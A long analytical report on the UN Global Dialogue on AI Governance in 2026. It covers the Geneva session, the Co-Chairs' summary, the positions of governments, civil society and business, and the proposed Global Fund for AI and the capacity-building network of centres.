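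Delegates also had little chance to respond to one another. Panellists had three minutes for each answer, and the moderators cut some of them off. Ten governments and eleven other participants made statements from the floor, so the great majority of delegations did not speak in this discussion. At least nine of the listed speakers, including Austria, Iran, Togo and Mastercard, did not come forward when called. Between the panels, organisers gave everyone four minutes to discuss with a stranger which single priority the discussion's leaders should report back, then began the next panel without asking for the answers.

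Geetha Raju, of the Centre for Responsible AI at an Indian Institute of Technology, could not get a visa at short notice, so a colleague spoke in her place. He said this showed how hard it is for people from poorer countries to take part.

Opinions of the whole session were mixed. In July the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held a private discussion of the summer's AI meetings. Tanner and colleagues reported that more than one participant called Geneva the first genuine opportunity for governments from the Global South to shape global AI governance, while others found the Geneva talks abstract and high-level. The safety discussion supports both views, because Bogantes presented a specific plan with a deadline but the format gave governments no way to accept or reject it.

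### The Co-Chairs' summary

On the first day, the AFP reporter also asked whether the session would end with a joint statement. López answered that there would be a Co-Chairs' summary, which, along with the Panel's report, would be a basis for the common understandings that governments are to seek in 2027. She also named the AI Partnership Hub, the voluntary platform where governments and others can list projects already under way. Such a list may help partners find one another, but it does not oblige anyone to start or fund a project.

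López and Tammsaar published the summary nine weeks after the session. They described how the process had unfolded and where it should go next, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. States did not negotiate or adopt the text, so it does not commit any government, even politically.

The Co-Chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. None of them commits anyone to act, and the table shows what each would need to become a commitment.

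| Area | What the Co-Chairs observed | What a commitment would need |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and effects | AI holds promise for development if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not just access | Someone responsible for weighing them, and a method |
| AI divides | Investment, cooperation, partnerships and access to technology are "essential" | An amount of money, donors and a deadline |
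| Human rights and children | Human rights, and protecting children in particular, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" | Specific duties for governments or companies |
| International cooperation | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" | An agreed division of work between the UN and other forums |

The wording on human rights is weaker than existing law, which requires governments to respect, not just consider, the rights in treaties they have ratified. It also obscures a division among governments. An article on EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the Geneva statements of the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law. The article considered access to technology the one recurring theme that could deliver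 some commitments.

Safety, which most groups outside government had ranked first, is not one of the four areas. Capacity-building, the governments' first choice, appears in two of them. The Co-Chairs mentioned harm to children and risks in general terms, but in these four areas they did not mention frontier AI, independent testing or incident reporting. The list of points on which views were converging therefore omits Guterres's common baselines and Bogantes's five-part plan.

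This does not necessarily mean that the Co-Chairs sided with governments, because they were looking for agreement and the discussion of safety had exposed disputes about who should set the standards and whether any should be binding. The Center on International Cooperation said that universal membership makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every member will accept. Nearly everyone can accept that AI divides exist and that children need protection, but agreeing on which tests a frontier model must pass is far harder.

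Some coverage made the outcome sound firmer than it was. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), published the day after the session by China's state news agency, Xinhua, stated that the Dialogue itself had called for a global governance system. Guterres and other speakers had made that call, but the Dialogue has no procedure for making one collectively.

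### What civil society groups asked for and did not get

Five civil society coalitions sent the Co-Chairs a list of requests in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published on 31 July, more than five weeks before the summary. The coalitions welcomed the session as an important start and praised the Co-Chairs' efforts to include different groups, but thought that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part and that participants had discussed human rights unevenly across the four themes.

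The groups got some of what they wanted, in general terms. The four areas of convergence include human rights, the protection of children and a role for participants outside government. The Co-Chairs also accepted that access to AI is not enough without the capacity to develop and govern it, which was close to the coalitions' own argument. But several of their specific requests are missing from the four areas:

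- a precautionary approach as the baseline for developing and deploying AI
- an acknowledgement that international law, including human rights law, already applies to AI
- human rights checks by governments and companies before harm occurs
- cooperation on legal liability, for example on tracing a harm to a particular design choice
- bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring
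- attention to how AI's effects differ by gender, age and disability

The Co-Chairs had good reasons to leave some of these out. A demand from five coalitions does not show that 163 delegations were converging on it, and a precautionary approach would require a major policy change from governments that want to speed up the use of AI. The coalitions' list of possible bans also included AI systems that enable lethal force, a subject the Dialogue's rules exclude.

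The Co-Chairs' omission of existing law is harder to explain, because acknowledging that human rights law already applies to AI would have created no new duties. On bans, the coalitions said that a 2024 General Assembly resolution had already dealt with AI uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. If they read that resolution correctly, the Co-Chairs recorded less agreement than governments had reached two years earlier.

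The coalitions had also asked for AI's environmental footprint to be a priority in New York, with mandatory impact assessments. The environment does not appear in the areas of convergence either, although Guterres had made it one of his four priorities in Geneva.

At the Geneva session on 7 July, Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video and deepfakes, asked governments to set up a working group on authentic content and reliable information before the New York session. The coalitions repeated the request and added that the group should have specific tasks and civil society at its centre. The areas of convergence do not include the proposal, and the Co-Chairs could not have created the group on their own authority.

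Stakeholders who met in Geneva just after the session complained that they could not see how their contributions affected the results. In its report on their discussions, the Global Network Initiative concluded that AI governance forums had created places for exchange but had not been transparent enough about how stakeholders' input shapes outcomes. The process took in more than 1,500 submissions and produced four broad areas of convergence, so most contributors would struggle to tell whether their own submissions had made any difference.

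The coalitions made practical requests that would be much easier to meet, because the next Co-Chairs could act on all of them without any government having to change its position on AI. The missing speakers and Raju's visa problem on 7 July show why the coalitions made these requests. They asked the UN to help participants from the Global South obtain visas, to confirm speakers once they are on the list, and to settle changes to panels at least two weeks in advance. They also wanted a way for people to contribute if they could not attend or speak.

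## Where do governments and companies stand?

The United States is the Dialogue's most powerful critic, although it still sends speakers. China, the European Union and the Group of 77 support the Dialogue but want different things from it. China wants the UN to be the main place where governments deal with AI. The EU wants discussions to start from independent evidence and human rights law, and developing countries want access to the technology and the means to govern it. Business groups also support the Dialogue, as long as it does not lead to binding rules.

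### The United States

The United States opposed the UN's plans at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, the day before the launch, according to CSIS. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the US. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied in an interview with NBC News (*U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*) that the Americans had misrepresented the UN's role. He said the new bodies were not "top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay with sovereign states.

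As Gill said, the resolution gives the Dialogue no power to regulate. But the United States also objects to what the Dialogue could become, and that concern has some basis. In Geneva, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI, which would have little effect unless governments applied them.

The fullest explanation of American policy came at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, declared: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He named the Dialogue as one of too many international forums with an atmosphere of fear, and gave several reasons for his position:

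- AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, so it should be local.
- Bureaucracy and central control would slow the adoption of AI, which he considers the main obstacle to its benefits.
- A focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.
- Governments that centralise control in the name of safety make it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny.

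His charge of fearfulness was premature. By February the Dialogue had held only its three-hour launch, and the organisers had picked three of the seven opening speakers to talk about economic growth. His point about developing countries is stronger, and some of their ministers said something similar in Geneva. But it is an argument against imposing costly rules on poor countries, and the Dialogue cannot impose rules.

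Kratsios also offered an alternative he called "real AI sovereignty", in which a country owns and uses the best technology available instead of waiting until it can build everything itself. The United States would supply that technology through its AI exports programme. He announced new financing programmes at several American agencies, a scheme to fit foreign companies' products into American AI systems, and a Tech Prosperity Corps, which would send technical volunteers abroad as part of the Peace Corps.

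Kratsios said developing countries face two extra barriers, a lack of money and a lack of technical skill. The Group of 77 identifies much the same barriers, but it wants financing and technology transfer through international cooperation, while Kratsios offered help to countries that import American AI.

The American offer also depends on the United States continuing to supply its best models, because a country that owns its data centres may still need a foreign government's permission to run those models in them. Tanner and colleagues reported that by July, many countries in a US-led technology partnership were seeking reassurance about this supply because the American government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

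The State Department was slightly more open to cooperation. In early June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, said the administration was "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies but was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. His examples were cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He said the administration had not made a final decision.

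Helberg seems to have had a smaller group in mind than the UN's membership. According to Nextgov, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports cooperation among "likeminded nations" but criticizes many international efforts for promoting burdensome regulation or coming under the influence of Chinese companies. A forum open to all 193 UN member states cannot be limited to likeminded nations because it includes China.

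The United States' speaker in Geneva was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, while many other countries sent ministers. According to the United Nations transcript, she did not criticise the Dialogue or repeat Kratsios's rejection of global governance before her speech broke off mid-sentence, presumably because her three minutes were up. She urged governments to adopt AI themselves and to build public trust in it. On security, she argued that only voluntary cooperation between governments and companies is "agile enough" to work, because companies, unlike governments, know where AI development stands and where it is heading.

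Her premise could support the opposite conclusion. If governments know much less than the companies, they have a good reason to require the companies to tell them more.

Despite this opposition, the United States let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August 2025, most likely because the resolution gave the Dialogue no authority over anyone. By dissociating itself from parts of the text, the United States could record its objections without forcing a vote it would have lost. It similarly endorsed the New Delhi summit's nonbinding declaration despite Kratsios's speech there.

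That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Panel has no authority either, and the United States still forced a vote on its members in February 2026. By then American officials had been publicly criticising the UN's work on AI for months. President Trump has also ordered the United States to withdraw from several international bodies and cut funding for others. The administration's objection to the UN as a venue had probably hardened since August.

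### China and its World AI Cooperation Organization

China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, repeated in the 6 July discussion of AI divides that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI. He also said that digital sovereignty means countries may choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). This was presumably aimed at the United States, which had added ten partners to its own technology grouping less than two weeks earlier. Jia and Kratsios both appealed to sovereignty, and each defined it in a way that would suit his own country's exporters.

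China has good reasons to prefer the UN, since developing countries form the majority there and China has spent years seeking their support on AI. With Zambia, it leads a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which has held four open meetings and brought nearly 200 representatives of member states to workshops in China. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the group in May that AI must not become "a game of the rich countries", and he wanted the Dialogue and the Panel to produce practical results as well as consensus (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*).

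China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented it as an answer to calls from the Global South and a way to narrow digital and AI divides. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Its headquarters will probably also be in Shanghai.

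WAICO is meant to serve the Global South, but its membership doesn't yet reflect that. Participants in the Brookings Institution's private discussion that July said the signatories were mainly large emerging economies, with no Western countries and few from Africa, which has 54 UN member states and some of the greatest needs. Tanner and colleagues reported that these participants thought the signing was for show and lacked clear commitments. Participants also suggested that China had done more to build capacity abroad by releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt, than through diplomatic promises.

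It is still unclear how the China-led WAICO would fit with the UN as the main channel. At the launch, Ma hoped the two would reinforce each other. Guterres was similarly diplomatic when he spoke beside President Xi Jinping in Shanghai, welcoming WAICO without giving it any of the UN's role. In *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*, he called WAICO the "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had launched in 2023, and praised China's open-source strategy. But he also said that the table at which every nation needs a seat "is now being built through the Global Dialogue", and told his hosts that human rights must be protected.

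WAICO and the Dialogue could avoid overlapping if WAICO handled joint projects and the Dialogue handled policy, but China's plans may not separate projects from policy. At the same conference, China's economic planning agency released an action plan for international cooperation on AI that included security governance as one of its eight areas.

### The European Union

The EU's main concern is that governments are making decisions about AI without enough evidence. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, spoke in Geneva for the EU and its member states. In the written text, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (European Union, 2026), he argued that governments were acting, or failing to act, based on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. The EU wants the Panel to give governments a factual baseline and to work free of outside influence. It fears that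 otherwise there will be a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technical progress regardless of the consequences.

Viola's speech in the hall was milder than the published text. According to the United Nations transcript, he praised the Panel but left out the warning about a race to the bottom and the call to protect the Panel from pressure. He probably cut them to save time, since the written text is much longer than the speech. Commentators who later quoted the warning took it from the published text.

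The EU also wants AI governance to rest on international human rights law. It argues that people will not adopt a technology they don't trust, and that governments earn that trust by protecting people's rights. Strickland also connected trust with adoption. To build trust, however, the EU relies on a law that covers its whole market, while the United States prefers voluntary cooperation with companies on security and a national framework that its legislators are still working out.

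Viola offered the EU's AI Act as experience others could learn from. But the EU had recently postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, Tanner and colleagues noted, so nobody can yet judge how well the most demanding part of the law works.

In the preparatory talks in New York in May, the EU said it wanted governments to prepare their institutions for AI agents, surveillance risks and harmful AI-generated content, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*. Its test of success in Geneva was much easier to meet, requiring that the Dialogue make the opportunities and challenges clearer and that participants show they were willing to keep working together.

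### The Group of 77

Speaking in Geneva for the Group of 77 and China, Uruguay's delegation said the Dialogue should be judged by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. The Group sees AI as "first and foremost, a development issue". The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, used almost the same words in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It added that these countries risk depending on foreign AI systems, including some trained on their own national data.

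Like the Panel, the Group argued that the divide is increasingly about who can shape AI, not just who can use it. It therefore asked for four things:

- capacity-building that strengthens universities, regulators and research centres, and goes beyond isolated training courses
- voluntary financing for infrastructure, skills and institutions
- a Dialogue that helps countries find partners and technical help, as well as exchange views
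- closer coordination between the Dialogue, the Panel and UN agencies

The Group asked only for voluntary contributions, so rich countries could welcome the request without giving any money.

The Group of 77's list also became less confrontational during the year. In January the group asked for technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries". In July it still wanted technology transfer but did not specify who should provide it. In April it wanted the Dialogue to discuss the effects of sanctions on developing countries' access to AI, the mining of minerals for AI hardware, and the accountability of technology companies. Its Geneva statement included none of these subjects and reduced the environment to a brief reference to "environmentally responsible" AI. The shorter list is easier for rich countries and companies to accept, but the group is also asking less of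 them.

Individual members were blunter, according to the United Nations transcript of the second afternoon. Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister said his country lacks scale but has to meet the same high standards as others, so it must choose between accepting unacceptable risks and falling behind. Pakistan's minister called inclusion without investment an empty promise.

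Indonesia's slogan fairly describes what poor countries can do, because a government without trained regulators cannot enforce complicated rules. But foreign AI systems are already arriving in these countries, and if they follow the slogan's order, people there could wait years for protection while their governments build capacity.

Members agreed much less about rules than about capacity. Indonesia rejected a single approach for all countries, while Bahrain was leading early work on a study for a possible global AI treaty. Zimbabwe wanted countries to recognise one another's AI ethics standards. Rwanda's minister, Paula Ingabire, complained that different rules in every African market make it hard for the continent's companies to grow. The Group can take a common position on capacity-building without settling these differences.

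### Who mentions human rights?

In an October post on EJIL: Talk!, three legal scholars compared the Geneva statements and found a division over human rights, with the EU, Australia and Uruguay on one side and the Group of 77, Türkiye and Japan on the other. They also found that the statement by the Group of Friends led by China and Zambia did not mention human rights.

The original texts confirm the scholars' reading of the EU, the Group of 77 and Japan, but the pattern is less clear when other speakers are included.

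| Speaker in Geneva | Human rights by name? | Related points |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Dignity, freedoms and well-being of individuals |
| India | Yes | Human oversight and preventing misuse |
| Indonesia | Yes | Privacy, transparency and accountability |
| Mozambique | Yes | Human dignity and international law |
| Group of 77 and China | No | International law, human oversight, safeguards against discrimination |
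| Japan | No | Violations of privacy |
| United States | No | Liberty and preventing censorship |
| United Kingdom | No | Existing rules, norms and principles |

The Group of 77's statement did not mention human rights, but some of the Group's members did, including India, Indonesia and Mozambique. The clearest case is Uruguay, which delivered the Group's statement but called in its national statement for AI governance grounded in human rights law.

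Leaving the words out of a three-minute speech is also weak evidence of opposition. The British minister did not use them, yet few people would conclude that the United Kingdom rejects human rights law. Japan's vice-minister spent much of his speech on the Hiroshima AI Process, whose principles about 70 countries and regions have endorsed, according to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

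The bloc statements are more revealing because members have to agree on them in advance. In its statement, the Group of 77 called for respect for international law, which includes human rights treaties for the states that have joined them. It also called for "full respect for national sovereignty" and for "policy space", meaning freedom for governments to choose their own policies. A government that objects to outside criticism of its surveillance could sign this statement more comfortably than the EU's.

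Countries that want human rights in the rules have organised as well. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries (about a fifth of the UN's members), called for AI governance "firmly anchored" in international human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. The division is among developing countries as well as between them and the West.

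### Business

Business groups want governments to help more people use AI and to keep the rules flexible. AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), dated the first day of the Geneva session, asks governments to invest in energy and networks, open up data and computing power, train people, support local start-ups, make rules compatible, work with companies, and adopt policies on how AI uses data. The companies say they are already investing in many of these areas, but they do not commit a specific sum or mention human rights.

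Most of these requests would suit the Group of 77, which also wants infrastructure and skills. The companies would profit too, since new data centres and trained users enlarge the market for AI. This shared interest doesn't settle who pays, but it makes capacity-building the easiest subject for the Dialogue.

CCIA, an American trade association for technology companies, said in its written submission before the session that the Dialogue should support cooperation without trying to create "binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes". It preferred voluntary technical standards, written by bodies in which industry plays a large part, on which each country could base its own rules. It wanted the Dialogue to collect examples of successful AI adoption and check on progress before the New York session.

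CCIA argues that conflicting national rules raise costs, especially for small companies that cannot afford lawyers in every market. The concern is reasonable, and Rwanda's minister made a similar point about Africa. Kratsios, by contrast, wants local governance and opposes imposing global standards. American companies therefore need more international coordination than their government will support at the UN, although neither wants it to be binding.

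The submission also shows where companies and governments disagree on substance:

- **Data.** CCIA opposes requirements to store data or run computing within a country, because AI needs large and varied datasets and specialised data centres take years to plan. Mali's minister told the Geneva session that countries of the Global South must have a sovereign right to collect, store and analyse their own data.
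- **Payment for training data.** CCIA argues that making developers pay for publicly available material would be unworkable and would slow innovation. The EU complained in its written statement that generative AI relies on the work of artists and journalists and threatens to replace them, so far without paying them adequately.
- **Who decides.** CCIA wants companies to take part on an "equal footing" with governments. The Group of 77 wants member states at the centre.

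CCIA could choose up to four of the resolution's seven subjects as its priorities. It picked safety, capacity-building, AI's wider effects and interoperability, and left out human rights, transparency and open-source AI. Because of the four-subject limit, these omissions don't mean that CCIA opposes work on those subjects. Elsewhere in the submission, it did oppose rules that force companies to disclose their source code.

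Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the UN stronger support than either business document. He told the closing plenary that AI had "raced forward" over the past year while governance had not kept pace, and that the UN was indispensable to catching up. By Microsoft's measure, 27% of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 15% in the Global South. Smith expected the North's rate to be more than double the South's within a year if the trend continued. Like CCIA, he wanted compatible rules to replace a patchwork that companies cannot navigate. He proposed no duties for companies, so his support would place little burden on Microsoft.

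The leaders of AI companies have less reason to wait for a three-minute slot at the Dialogue because they can also reach governments more directly, in smaller meetings. In June, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to lunch with the G7 leaders. ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission, which first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, brings heads of state together with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. It has about 44 members, and its priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

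### Pax Silica and countries in more than one camp

The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration. Ten partners joined at a second summit in Washington on 25–26 June 2026: the EU and three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and Kazakhstan. Tanner and colleagues reported that this brought the number of signatories to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI policies that promote growth.

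Pax Silica deals with supply chains rather than rules for AI, so it does not compete directly with the Dialogue. Its first project is a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals by verifying their origin, starting with Panama's ports and customs. The State Department expected to fund three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. Several participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the partnership had much to offer yet, because it had no public framework or roadmap and its funding was small for its ambitions.

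Participants also worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would turn AI governance into a contest between two blocs. Many governments are avoiding a choice between the two. El Salvador, a member of the Group of 77, joined Pax Silica ten days before its UN ambassador co-chaired the Geneva session. Its vice-president, Félix Ulloa, called the Dialogue a historic opportunity at that session, according to the United Nations transcript. Costa Rica, which also belongs to the Group of 77, joined Pax Silica at the same summit as El Salvador. It helped negotiate the Dialogue's rules and led the discussion of safety in Geneva.

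Joining the American partnership does not commit a country to American views on regulation. The EU still asked for governance based on human rights law when it spoke in Geneva. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026) reports that at a side event there, the Greek ambassador Ioannis Ghikas stressed the need to press the EU for a regulatory framework for its own frontier AI systems. Argentina has been more consistent, since it rejected the resolution that created the Dialogue and then joined the partnership.

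Other governments keep links with both the United States and China. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June. Three weeks later, its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, and the prime minister of Thailand attended the Shanghai conference, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Attending did not require them to join WAICO. In Geneva, Thailand's digital minister said his country had strong partnerships with all the major AI ecosystems, and offered Thailand as a place where other governments could test AI rules in practice.

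The United States and China have shown less flexibility. In July, participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI that autumn unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving openly released models. Both countries, the EU, the Group of 77 and the main business groups appear to have kept the same positions on the Dialogue from September to early December 2026.

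## What is the UN offering countries that lack AI capacity?

The UN offers these countries a network of training and research centres, which opened in July 2026, and help writing a national AI strategy. Secretary-General Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI of up to $3 billion, but nobody appears to have pledged money to it as of early December 2026.

Guterres made capacity the third pillar of the UN's work on AI. The other two, policy and science, do little for a government without specialists. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye of Senegal, who served on the UN's Advisory Body, said in New Delhi that the network was conceived alongside the Panel and the Dialogue to fill this gap, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). The UN presumably had a political reason too, since governments put capacity first in their submissions before Geneva.

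Capacity building nevertheless has the weakest basis of the three pillars. The General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue by resolution, but member states only asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" for capacity building. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks promises in the Global Digital Compact, marks this milestone as completed because he submitted a report.

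### What countries lack

Computing power is the most visible gap, as the Panel's supercomputer figures showed, but countries also lack skills. Skill levels differ widely among developing countries. In UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, the least developed countries (the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable) scored on average less than half as high on skills as other developing countries, and less than a third as high as developed ones.

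Many countries also lack data in their own languages. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the Panel's November 2026 brief on the subject. The Panel found that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. A model that is safe enough in English may therefore be less safe in a country that had no part in testing it.

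Most UN member states also had no national AI strategy in 2024. The share without one was 59% overall and 84% among the least developed countries, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). These figures understate the problem, because many governments that have a strategy have no clear plan for carrying it out.

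Using AI is becoming more affordable for poor countries while building frontier AI is becoming less affordable, so whether the overall gap is growing depends on what a country wants to do. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), a white paper from the University of Oxford, explains that developers need less and less computing power to reach a given level of capability, but the amount they use to train the most advanced models keeps rising exponentially.

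### What a country would receive

Guterres submitted his report on financing in July 2025. He sorted countries into five tiers:

| Tier | What a country typically has |
|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable internet and electricity, little usable data, few specialists and usually no AI strategy |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or government, a few pilot projects and a small pool of specialists |
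| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or computing clusters, stronger university courses and some start-ups |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | AI in wide use across government and business, and access to advanced cloud computing |
| 4, "AI developers" | The computing power and expertise to build large models |

The Fund would concentrate on tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1. It would aim to give each country a "minimum irreducible capacity" of basic skills, computing power, data, reusable models, a national strategy and links with other countries. A tier 0 country might get a small amount of local computing power backed by cloud services, a national AI centre, and training for officials and students. It could then try out AI in clinics, schools or farming, and its regulators would know more about the products companies were selling them.

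Guterres estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. He did not say how many countries, but expected most to be least developed, landlocked or small island states. If the 92 UN members in those categories shared the money equally, each would receive between $11 million and $33 million. That could pay for a national centre and a lot of skills training, but developing a single leading AI model can cost hundreds of millions.

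The report also proposed two cheaper measures: a platform where funders would coordinate to avoid paying for the same projects twice, and a service that would match countries with offers of training, data or computing. Coordination is needed. For example, an African summit in 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, but the United Nations noted that several such announcements had not identified a source of money. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

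### Where the money would come from

Most of the Fund's money would come from government and philanthropic grants. Development banks could add loans, including concessional ones, which have easier terms than commercial loans. Countries in the lowest tiers have few other options, because private investors see too little chance of a return there.

The more inventive proposals have larger problems:

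- **A share of digital transactions.** Large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, they would have to include $2 trillion of transactions to raise $1 billion. Guterres's model was an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. But passengers have to pay that charge where governments impose it, while platforms could stop donating whenever they liked.
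- **AI development bonds.** Donor governments would make binding pledges over many years, and the Fund would borrow against them to spend the money sooner. This worked well for vaccines. It suits training and institutions better than computer chips, which could be obsolete long before donors had finished paying for them.
- **Debt swaps.** Creditors would cancel part of a country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity. This would free up money only if the country had otherwise been going to repay the debt.
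- **Computing credits.** Companies would give countries time on their cloud computers, free or at a low price. This is probably the quickest form of help to arrange, but when the credits run out, the country has to pay the normal price or move its work elsewhere.

Guterres wanted a steering committee to run the Fund, with members including donors, UN agencies and representatives of the countries receiving money. Independent experts would assess projects, and the Fund would publish its contributions and decisions. He also wanted the Fund to close once it had met its goals.

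He suggested borrowing another idea from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which releases money as countries reach agreed targets. This discourages waste, but it could penalise the governments that need help most, since they have the fewest staff to meet targets and prove they have met them. The report partly addresses this by keeping ordinary grants for tier 0 countries, so they can plan ahead.

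### The Fund since September 2025

In New Delhi, Guterres set a $3 billion target for the Fund, the top of his earlier range, five months after promising consultations on it at the launch of the Dialogue. Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports the target and his comment that it was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion, and there are very few of them.

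Guterres told delegates in Geneva on 6 July that he would "shortly" submit his recommendations for the Fund to the General Assembly. Five months later, there was no public sign that he had done so. The Fund therefore has a target and an outline of how it would work, but no agreed rules, host or donors.

No government appears to have campaigned against the Fund itself. The United States is the most likely opponent, but its public objections concern control of AI. In September 2026 President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A voluntary fund for training and computing would not control AI, but the Trump administration distrusts the UN on AI and promotes its own exports, so it is unlikely to pay for one.

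The Fund will also lose its main sponsor when Guterres's term ends on 31 December. He gave his final address to the General Assembly on 22 September (Slodkowski, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026). No resolution requires the UN to create the Fund, so his successor could drop the idea without asking anyone.

### How large is $3 billion?

In Geneva, Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached $500 billion the previous year. The Fund would need two to four years to spend its $3 billion. Spread over four years, that is $750 million a year, or about 0.15% of the private figure.

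The Fund could not close the gap in computing power, and was never meant to. Most of the corporate spending in this comparison is on data centres for advanced AI, which companies expect to be profitable. The Fund would pay for basic skills and equipment in places where investors see no prospect of profit. A few million dollars can make a large difference to a country with almost no specialists.

The UN's fundraising record is a better guide to whether it can raise the money. Its Digital Cooperation Fund, which began in 2023, supports digital projects, including AI governance. By March 2026, a dozen governments and foundations had committed $8.6 million to it, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The target for the Global Fund for AI is about 350 times as much. The older fund never tried to raise billions, so its record doesn't prove that the UN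 can't, but donors would have to give far more to the new one.

### The network of centres

The Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building has made more progress, mainly because its members contribute what they already have. The Advisory Body proposed the network, and Saudi Arabia and Kenya took up the idea early. At a meeting in Riyadh, they urged other countries to join, Zawya reported. Fourteen countries had nominated centres by February 2026, and more than 20 had by July.

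Representatives founded the network in Geneva on 5 July, the day before the Dialogue opened. Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) reported that 19 countries and organisations signed the network's cooperation framework. Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026) names 12 countries and the African Union among the signatories at the ceremony. Germany is the only Western country it names. The total of 19 is lower than Guterres's figure of more than 20, probably because some governments had nominated a centre that had not yet signed.

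Members plan to develop courses, open up access to computing and data, and share research. Astana Hub, which signed for Kazakhstan, says members will give developing countries technical, educational and expert support. Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide, and members are writing a guide for countries that have no centre yet. None of these accounts mentions a budget, so the help a country gets will depend on what other members can spare.

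Fudan University in Shanghai hosts the Chinese member of the UN network. This centre helped lead the preparations with institutions from Senegal and India, and led the planning of the interim secretariat and detailed rules. China therefore has influence in the UN network as well as in WAICO, its own AI organisation. WAICO's founding members include ten African countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

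One example of what members can offer is a Saudi programme for women, a 26-hour online course that leads to a Microsoft certificate. Digital Watch reported that 6,000 women from 86 countries completed it in about a year. Kenya used a version to train more than 300 women in its foreign ministry. The organisers gave a completion rate of 89%, but 29,000 women had registered, so the rate must leave out most of them, perhaps because they had not yet started. The programme shows that a centre can teach the basics cheaply across many countries, but not how many of the women went on to use AI at work. A short course also cannot train the engineers and regulators a country needs.

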